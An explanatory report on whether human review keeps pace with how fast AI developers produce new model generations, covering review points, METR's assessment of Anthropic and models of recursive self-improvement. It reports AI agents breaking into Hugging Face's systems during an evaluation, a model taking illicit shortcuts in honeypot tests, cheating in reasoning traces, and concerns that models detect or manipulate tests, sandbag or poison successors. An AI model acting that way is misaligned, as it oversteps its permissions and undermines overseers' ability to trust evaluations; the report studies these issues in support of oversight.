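# Human review capacity and the pace at which AI systems produce new model generations

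## What a model generation is and where people check it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, and build each model's replacement while customers are still using it. People check the new model at several points during development. They read the code that trains it, test what it can do and how it behaves, write down how dangerous they judge it to be, and decide whether to continue. Human review capacity is the amount of this checking that qualified people can do in a given time.

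For most of the field's history, people built AI systems as well as checking them, which somewhat limited how far building could get ahead of checking. AI systems now write much of the code and run some of the experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and what people achieve. Automated researchers can widen this gap by producing more code, experiments and decisions per day than people can review. They can also narrow it by freeing human researchers for review and leaving detailed logs of their work.

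### Research and pretraining

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and assembling data), running them, and analysing the results. Much of this happens at small scale, with a team trying a change on a small model and keeping it if it helps. The changes that are kept go into a pretraining run, which trains a very large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents. A big run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant.

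The review point here is the change to the training code or data, which a second person ideally reads before it takes effect. Outsiders know little about how often this happens. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose what proportion of changes to their training pipelines a human expert reviews, and by what method. This modest request is important because later tests sample only some of a model's behaviour, so a flaw that entered with the data can stay hidden if nobody thinks to test for it.

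### Reinforcement learning and the tests that follow

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks, a grader scores its attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage plays a large part in turning a base model into a system that can write software or work alone for hours. People then run capability tests to measure what the model can do, above all whether it can do dangerous things, and alignment tests to measure whether it tends to follow instructions, respect its permissions and avoid cheating.

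OpenAI's flagship Astra, which the company began to release in September 2026, went through both. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known software flaws that a model must turn into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the same material in training, staff built a fresh set of 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tried the model against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into attacks. Relying more on this follow-up work than on the perfect score, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities.

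The alignment tests drew on an incident earlier that summer, when OpenAI's agents, during a cyber evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI rebuilt the hardest tasks from that evaluation as "honeypots", simulations with a tempting illicit shortcut. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went for the shortcut in 56% of tests that simulated the original environment, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is in a simulation. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety policy that AI systems may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing".

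Reviewers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) gives an example. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before OpenAI released the model. The review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. Reasoning text may not fully or faithfully show what drives a model, so evaluators also have to test whether it does.

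Developers decide whether to proceed during this stage as well as at its end. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it did smaller ones. The company's aim was to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28.

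### Internal use and recursive self-improvement

A developer's own staff usually get a new model before anyone else and use it to write code, run experiments, generate training data and test other models. Most writers call this internal deployment, but Charnock and colleagues reserve the term for models that do such privileged work, whether or not the public can also use them. They cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex.

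Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which a model speeds up the making of the next, more capable model, which then speeds up the one after that. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and adds "We are not there yet". The broader meaning is more useful for thinking about review, because a loop with people still in it can already outpace the people who do the checking. The loop doesn't have to accelerate without limit, since Chan and colleagues note that a shortage of computing power, or the difficulty of fitting AI into real work, could dampen it.

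A model can write the code and prepare the data for its successor without ever being released to the public. Charnock and colleagues warn that if the model has acquired bad goals, or an intruder has tampered with it, it could also corrupt safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the successor's training data. A check just before release comes too late to prevent any of this.

When a company releases a model, users and journalists find problems, and the company often responds. Internal use produces no such signals, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), even though internal decisions shape later public systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". That finding is now somewhat out of date because California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly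 summaries. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about internal deployments companies should disclose.

Internal use is also a review point, and sometimes a productive one. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI gave some staff a model trained for long-running tasks. This use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, but only after the model was already at work inside the company. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole task runs, and then restored limited access.

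As a partial answer, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that alignment, security and safety work are exempt and that Anthropic alone decides what qualifies. The objection is fair, because much research on how models behave serves both safety and capability.

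### The written judgement and the decision to proceed

At some point people have to turn test results into a judgement, and they write it down in one of several kinds of document.

A *system card* describes a single model's test results, safeguards and known failings, and is usually published at release. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published a similar safety overview that covered attempts to get round the model's refusals and a set of alignment evaluations.

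Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, Anthropic publishes a company-wide *risk report* every three to six months. Each report covers all public models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models in earlier reports. If such an internal model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days from recognising the risk to publish a separate analysis.

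A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic recommends something similar for the whole industry, asking developers to make "a strong argument" that particular harms will not occur. It also warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, reviewers should consider that those systems may have manipulated the evidence.

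Two Anthropic documents from November 2026 show the difference between judging a model and judging a company. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares them. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, gave the view that this model had not met the company's threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress. A filing to investors the next day stated that Anthropic had determined the threshold to be met, based on the future models it expected. Both can be true, as Zinner observes, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the larger finding in the filing.

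At Anthropic, specialists draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must explicitly approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Under the company's own policy, holding a model back depends a good deal on his willingness to do so.

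### Who does the reviewing

The developer's own staff do most of the checking. They have the most access and context, but they work for an organisation that wants the model finished.

Outside evaluators such as METR are more independent but have less access. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, the organisation accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it model access and usage credits. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), in the original version of its review, responded that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This criticism leaves open whether the risk was in fact high.

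Limited access weakens outside review. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared internal data and let METR interview its researchers, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the response of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both points seem right, so the public has to take METR's word for much of the result. McCandlish distinguished this assessment from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised, who are outsiders working inside a company with access close to an employee's.

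The main government institutes that test models and safeguards are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both of them non-public versions of the filters meant to block dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks (prompting methods that work across many requests), and that the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

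### Which models count as a generation

People in the field use "generation" loosely. It can mean a new base model, produced by a new pretraining run. It can also mean the same base model after further reinforcement learning, which may be considerably more capable, or the next model a company sells, which excludes any it keeps for internal use.

Whether Anthropic slowed down in autumn 2026 depends on whether one counts pretraining runs or product releases. The company delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Yet it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, as Tech Trenches points out. METR had also learned of three further models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up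 its own development?*, their training finished in July, August–September and September–October respectively, and all three were still unreleased when METR published on November 5.

From here on, a model generation is a newly trained model that becomes the developer's most capable system, whether or not the developer releases it. A smaller, cheaper variant of an existing model does not count, but another round of reinforcement learning does if it produces the developer's new best model. Anthropic's three codenamed models are three generations only if each was more capable than the one before. This definition suits the question of review because the most capable model is the one most likely to help build the next. However, outsiders often cannot apply it, because only the developer knows what it has trained and when.

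### Interval, hours and latency

Three quantities describe whether checking keeps up with building: how often new work is finished, how many hours people spend checking it, and how long the results take to arrive. Suppose a crew building a block of flats adds a floor every ten days. Two inspectors spend three hours each on every floor and send a sample of its concrete to a laboratory, which waits 28 days for the sample to harden before crushing it to measure its strength.

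The ten days correspond to the *succession interval*, the calendar time between one generation and the next at the same developer. The inspectors' six hours are the *review hours*, the total human working time spent checking one generation. The 28 days are the *review latency*, the elapsed time from the start of a review to a usable verdict, however many people work on it. If the inspectors run short of hours, the city can hire more of them. The *review load*, hours needed divided by hours available, measures that shortage. Hiring more inspectors doesn't shorten the 28-day wait for the laboratory's report on a floor, and by the time the report arrives, two more floors stand above it.

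METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, The Indian Express reports. Going by the months given for the codenamed models, Anthropic finished training Model 4, and perhaps Model 3, during that time.

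## How often new generations appear now

Outsiders usually know when a model was released but rarely know when its training ended. Counting releases is still a sensible start, because a developer has to train at least as many models as it releases.

### Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It also lists the models that set a new record. The current run of records began in September 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

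| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI score | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 136.6 | |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 31, 2025 | 144.6 | 104 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 147.1 | 16 |

The next model on the list is o3-pro, which is o3 with more computing time for each question. The top of the index can therefore change without anyone training a new model.

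Since September 2024 the record score has risen fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. These figures suggest that the frontier sped up once, at roughly the time reasoning models arrived, and then kept a steady pace. OpenAI's Astra fits this pattern, as it scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored thirteen months earlier.

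Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, may not fit the trend. Globaia, a dashboard that charts Epoch's data, lists its score as 174. That is seven points above Astra after about two months, when the trend predicts a gain of two to three. However, Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models, which can move old scores by several points. GPT-4, for example, has a score of 125.8 in Epoch's earlier analysis and 122 on the dashboard. A shift of that size could account for about half of the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2.

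Epoch puts the median time that a model stays at the top of the index at about seven weeks. This figure pools every developer, so each company can take longer than that to replace its own best model. If three companies each released a new top model every 21 weeks, with their release dates evenly spread, the record would change hands every seven weeks, but each company's reviewers would have 21 weeks between models. Something like this happened in early 2025, when Google DeepMind held the record for the last 16 of the 120 days between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

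The pooled figure can also be too long, because the list of records omits a company's new best model if a rival's model already scores higher, and it omits models that stay inside the company. One developer's succession interval could therefore be longer or shorter than seven weeks. The combined rate is closer to what outside evaluators face, since METR, the government institutes and others like them test models from several companies. Even for them, seven weeks is probably too long, because they also test models that set no record.

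### Anthropic's releases in 2026

The pace of a single developer's releases is closer to what matters for review. These were Anthropic's main releases in 2026, excluding its cheaper Sonnet and Haiku models.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 45 |
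| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | 48 |

The June date is the system card's, and the July date is when ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, published its scores for Opus 5. Reuters and 9to5Mac reported the September releases. The April date for Mythos Preview is the least informative, because Anthropic's staff had the model before anyone else. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its launch.

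From June to November, the average gap between releases was 38 days. But some of these releases may not be new generations in the sense used here, because Anthropic sells Opus alongside its Fable and Mythos models, and a new Opus may not have outperformed the best Fable or Mythos model available at the time. Counting only Fable and Mythos, the gaps are 84 and 69 days, about twice as long on average. These figures exclude any models Anthropic did not release.

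### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about what happens before release is the investigation METR published on November 5. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees on subjects that METR and the company had agreed on beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive topics.

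METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. Anthropic supplied most of the data it asked for. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of that material:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount that AI agents spent on them;
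- historical data on the efficiency of training, and on the computing power that went into it;
- staff numbers, counts of code changes and spending on AI agents over time;
- internal surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them;
- internal documents about research that AI systems had done on their own.

Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration also met often with METR's team, collected data and commented on the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld something it considered too sensitive.

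The central result is an acceleration factor, the current rate of capability progress divided by an earlier rate. METR calculated it from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which the company can also compute for unreleased models. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks in that one year as in the previous two.

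That interval reflects uncertainty within one way of doing the calculation. When METR made other defensible choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, or hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent climb look steeper than it was. Another possibility it raises is that other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide.

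The 1.4 helps explain how Anthropic's pace could nearly double while Epoch's record line stayed straight. Epoch takes the best public model from any company, whereas METR followed a single company and included models the public had never seen. A company that starts behind the frontier and catches up will accelerate even if the frontier doesn't. METR lists an unusually slow period at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as one reason its estimate might be too high.

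Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. Some disagreement within the team remained. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks with results that are easy to check. Epoch AI gives a similar caveat about its own measurements, that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

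There are also reasons to think that 1.9 is too low. METR notes that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects, and that some growth rates had recently risen again. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, and once a model gets nearly every question right, a better model can't score much higher. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

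The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is even less certain. METR guesses about 80%. On that estimate, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power spent on training, was not the cause, but it thinks other factors besides AI contributed a good deal in late 2025. People were still central to the work. METR learned that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting staff and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" in that direction.

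The assessment is unusually detailed for an outside review, but readers can check little of it. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them. The cuts covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better models from the same computing power), and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing it might not have settled the question, but it would have let other experts debate the interpretations.

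Some details of the process also affect how far to trust the result. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, so METR reached no conclusion about that. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. These details show how much an outside evaluator depends on the company it evaluates, though they don't suggest that the estimate is wrong.

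### The three unreleased models

Anthropic's three codenamed models finished training in July (Model 2), August or September (Model 3), and September or October (Model 4), which gives a rough estimate of the interval between models inside the company.

These dates give only a rough range for the time between models. If Model 2 finished on July 31 and Model 4 on September 1, the two gaps between the three models average 16 days. If Model 2 finished on July 1 and Model 4 on October 29, when METR's work ended, they average 60 days. Using the middle of each period gives gaps of 46 and 31 days, an average of a little over five weeks. That average is about half the time between Anthropic's public Fable releases.

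METR's public report doesn't establish whether each of the three was a new generation, but there is some indirect evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its acceleration at 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included new, unreleased models. Adding those models could steepen the trend only if at least some of them scored above the trend for the public models. But this doesn't show that Model 3 beat Model 2, or that Model 4 beat Model 3.

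The dates also don't show how long each model took to make, since a company can train several at once. For reviewers, the finishing dates matter more than how long each model took, because each date marks another completed model to review.

It's also unclear how long the three models went unreleased. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published, and these could be among the three under other names. If either is Model 4, it was released between 11 days and about ten weeks after its training ended. If either is Model 2, the gap was more than three months. METR's list also includes a 2022 model that Anthropic never released, so keeping a model back is not new.

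### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic publishes several measures of its own acceleration, and they are easy to confuse because they describe different things.

The measure closest to METR's is how fast benchmark scores are growing compared with the past. The September system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, thezvi notes, and the later one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR got 1.9 by adding still newer models. The rise therefore partly reflects which models each calculation included.

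Anthropic's August risk report estimated a slightly different quantity, how much AI speeds up the company's research. The public version put this at "not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

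The difference between slightly under two and slightly over two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, so it can't show whether the company is above or below that threshold, and a reader could have used it to support either the November system card or the filing to investors.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. The increase doesn't show that development has sped up, because a company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and move no faster if the slow steps lay elsewhere.

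Some of Anthropic's other figures are much larger. Tom's Hardware lists several from June 2026: a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, and Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of how much each new model can speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited these numbers and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. Anthropic warns that the figure for merged code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

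Anthropic's staff gave similarly high estimates in informal polls. Those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

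These numbers are consistent with a doubling of overall progress. If AI makes coding ten times faster but coding was only half of the work, the whole job takes 55% as long, so its speed less than doubles. The other half might be waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next. This limit on overall speed helps reviewers less because they have to check the code that engineers submit. Eightfold growth in code can therefore add far more to their work than a doubling in benchmark progress would suggest.

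McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, promised in November that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its pace. That analysis would be more useful than the existing figures if it gave each model's score and the date its training finished, because outsiders could then calculate the succession interval directly.

### More frequent generations or larger steps

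Progress can accelerate because new generations appear more often or because each one improves more in capability over the last. The rate of progress is the average improvement per generation divided by the average interval between generations. At 14 points a year, a company that replaces its best model every 12 weeks gains about three points each time. It can double its rate by making the same gain every six weeks, or by keeping the 12-week interval and gaining more than six points each time.

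METR's 1.9 is a ratio of rates, so it could reflect more frequent generations or larger steps between them, but the two affect reviewers very differently. If a new generation arrives every six weeks instead of every 12, reviewers have half as long for each one, and an eight-week test is out of date before it finishes. If generations still arrive every 12 weeks but the steps are larger, the previous generation's tests are more likely to be too easy, and the new model is more likely to be able to do something nobody has prepared for.

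Mythos Preview appears to be a large step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether the jump came from a larger model, since leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new tier above Opus, codenamed Capybara. If size was the reason, the jump could be temporary, and later models would return to a slower pace as growth in computing power went back to trend. The jump might also be smaller than it seems, because Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its scores on them relative to Epoch's independent tests.

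According to thezvi, the unreleased models that followed Mythos rule out the idea that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, though one could argue for it from the public models alone. His argument is reasonable, but it relies on AECI scores from Anthropic, the same kind of evidence that might have exaggerated the jump in the first place. The training dates are firmer because they don't depend on any benchmark. Three models finishing training within four months is a fast pace, and it means more frequent reviews even if each model was only slightly better than the last.

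## How short the interval could become

Building a new generation combines research, which AI can speed up, with steps that take about the same time no matter how good the researchers are, such as the final training run and any test with a minimum length. As AI speeds up the research, these fixed steps take up a larger share of the interval between generations and eventually limit how short it can become.

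### Fixed time and research time

A simple formula for the succession interval is:

interval = fixed time + research time ÷ speed-up

The speed-up here applies only to research, unlike METR's figure of 1.9, which covers Anthropic's progress as a whole.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer needs 16 weeks of research before it can start a final training run, then 10 weeks for that run and the tests it will not skip. Without help from AI, a generation takes 26 weeks. If AI doubles the speed of research, the interval falls to 18 weeks, and at ten times the speed it falls to 11.6 weeks. However fast research becomes, the interval can't fall below the 10 weeks needed for training and testing. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a developer that has cut this fixed time to four weeks.

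| Research speed-up | Research time (weeks) | Interval with 10 fixed weeks | Interval with 4 fixed weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 26 | 20 |
| 2 times | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 times | 3.2 | 13.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 | 4 |

If 10 weeks of a 26-week interval are fixed, making research ten times as fast shortens the interval to 11.6 weeks, so generations arrive only 2.2 times as often. Making research twenty times as fast saves less than one more week, while halving the fixed time saves five. A developer with very fast AI researchers therefore gains most by shortening training and testing. Two weeks of tests would take up 8% of the original interval but 17% of the shorter one.

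The formula assumes that a developer finishes one generation before starting the next. A company with enough chips can overlap them. Two teams that each need ten weeks could stagger their work and finish a model every five weeks, and Anthropic may have done something similar with its three codenamed models. Overlapping gives reviewers more models to check but speeds up the feedback loop less, because a model can't help design a successor that is already in training.

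### Ways to shorten the fixed time

The largest fixed step is usually the training run. Runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They describe two ways around a long run, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

One way to shorten the interval is to train more efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes nine weeks to train today would take three weeks to train a year from now on the same chips. But the developer could instead keep the nine-week run and get a better model, and competition gives it a strong reason to do so.

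A developer could also shorten the interval by stopping a training run early and accepting a smaller improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that halving the computing power used in a run lowers a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. This estimate comes from comparing different models, so it is only a rough guide to what one company would lose.

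A developer can also skip pretraining and improve an existing base model with more reinforcement learning. This probably offers the shortest intervals, since the developer can repeat it several times on one base. The returns may diminish, however, and the developer would then need a new base and have to wait for another full pretraining run.

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research non-profit Forethought, concludes that retraining would slow this acceleration but not stop it. In its spreadsheet model, if the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months except under extreme assumptions. If the first run lasts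 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long, and more than seven months. Forethought calls this a rough research note, but the results suggest that the length of a training run at the start of an explosion would greatly affect how much time people have to respond.

### What could slow the research

The formula divides all of the research time by the speed-up, which overstates how much AI can shorten the interval. Researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments to finish, and faster thinking doesn't make the chips run faster. If six of the 16 research weeks are spent waiting, a tenfold speed-up of the other ten shortens the interval to 17 weeks instead of 11.6, and the lower limit rises from 10 weeks to 16.

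Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took the rest. AI systems that do research now need some of the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Experiments may have to grow along with the models, because some improvements work on a small model but fail on a large one, so a company may have to test them near full size. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow. They add that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and that AI might find better ways to do this.

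Data could also be a limit. Chan and colleagues write that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers work around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers check out. AI research suits this method fairly well, because a change to a training program either speeds it up or doesn't. Biology suits it less, since checking an answer may require a slow and noisy experiment.

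Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so the 16 weeks in the formula would grow. If each generation needs twice as much research as the last, AI has to double the speed of research each time just to keep the interval the same.

### How a speed-up could feed itself

Whether the speed-up outweighs the growing difficulty depends on how much each generation helps to build the next. Cunningham of METR and his eight co-authors model this as a loop in which more capable AI raises the effective amount of research, more research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces more capable AI. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with no extra people or chips.

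The calibration assumes that a model one ECI point better than its predecessor makes research 15% more productive. Efficiency is estimated to have grown about as fast as research effort in the past, so 15% more research eventually gives about 15% more efficiency, which is worth roughly one more ECI point. Each gain therefore leads to another of about the same size. If one point adds more than 15% to research, the gains grow with each round, and if it adds less, they fade.

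The measured productivity gain per point is below 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that AI had made them four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, and it had given them no benefit at the time of 3.7 Sonnet, the gain would be about 9% per point. A 15% gain per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

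Later polls of Anthropic's staff could change this picture, because the gain that staff reported doubled within a few months to about 12 times. If the models improved by less than five ECI points in that time, the reported gain grew by more than 15% per point. But METR's reasons for treating the polls as very weak evidence apply here too.

Even a self-sustaining loop may last only for a while or work only in some areas. If AI improves one part of training and leaves another unchanged, the unchanged part eventually becomes the bottleneck and the spurt ends. AI could also become much better at optimising training, where results are easy to check, while improving slowly at less tidy work elsewhere in the economy.

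Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI did all of the research. The result depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. When *r* is 1, growth in the AI workforce offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and progress continues at the same rate. Above 1, progress accelerates. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

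A three-month pretraining run could not finish within a five-week interval. Either developers would get most of the gains by improving existing base models, or each new base model would improve on the last by about as much as models now improve in two and a half years.

Chan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for essentially the same quantity as *r*, which is enough to sustain progress but not to accelerate it. The difference between 1 and 1.2 determines whether full automation leads to an explosion, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in the data.

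Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at Forethought and one of Chan's co-authors, has done much of the work on models of this type. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he estimates that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations today, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of AI copies. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build a simulation around four quantities:

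- how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research;
- the returns to research effort;
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits;
- how much additional AI researchers help when they are all working at once.

The last of these matters because a million copies don't do a million times the work. Many would pursue the same idea or wait for one another's results. A high value for the first quantity makes the explosion start fast, but it is brief if software is already close to its limits.

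### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts dates for this process. Its model first estimates when AI will automate coding, then when AI will match people's "research taste", meaning their judgement about which experiments are worth running. The model then simulates the feedback loop.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explains a simplified version of the first stage, based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 and that the part above 1 was doubling every five months. He put full automation, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives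 a date of May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the starting value for uplift. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought that figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the result by about a year.

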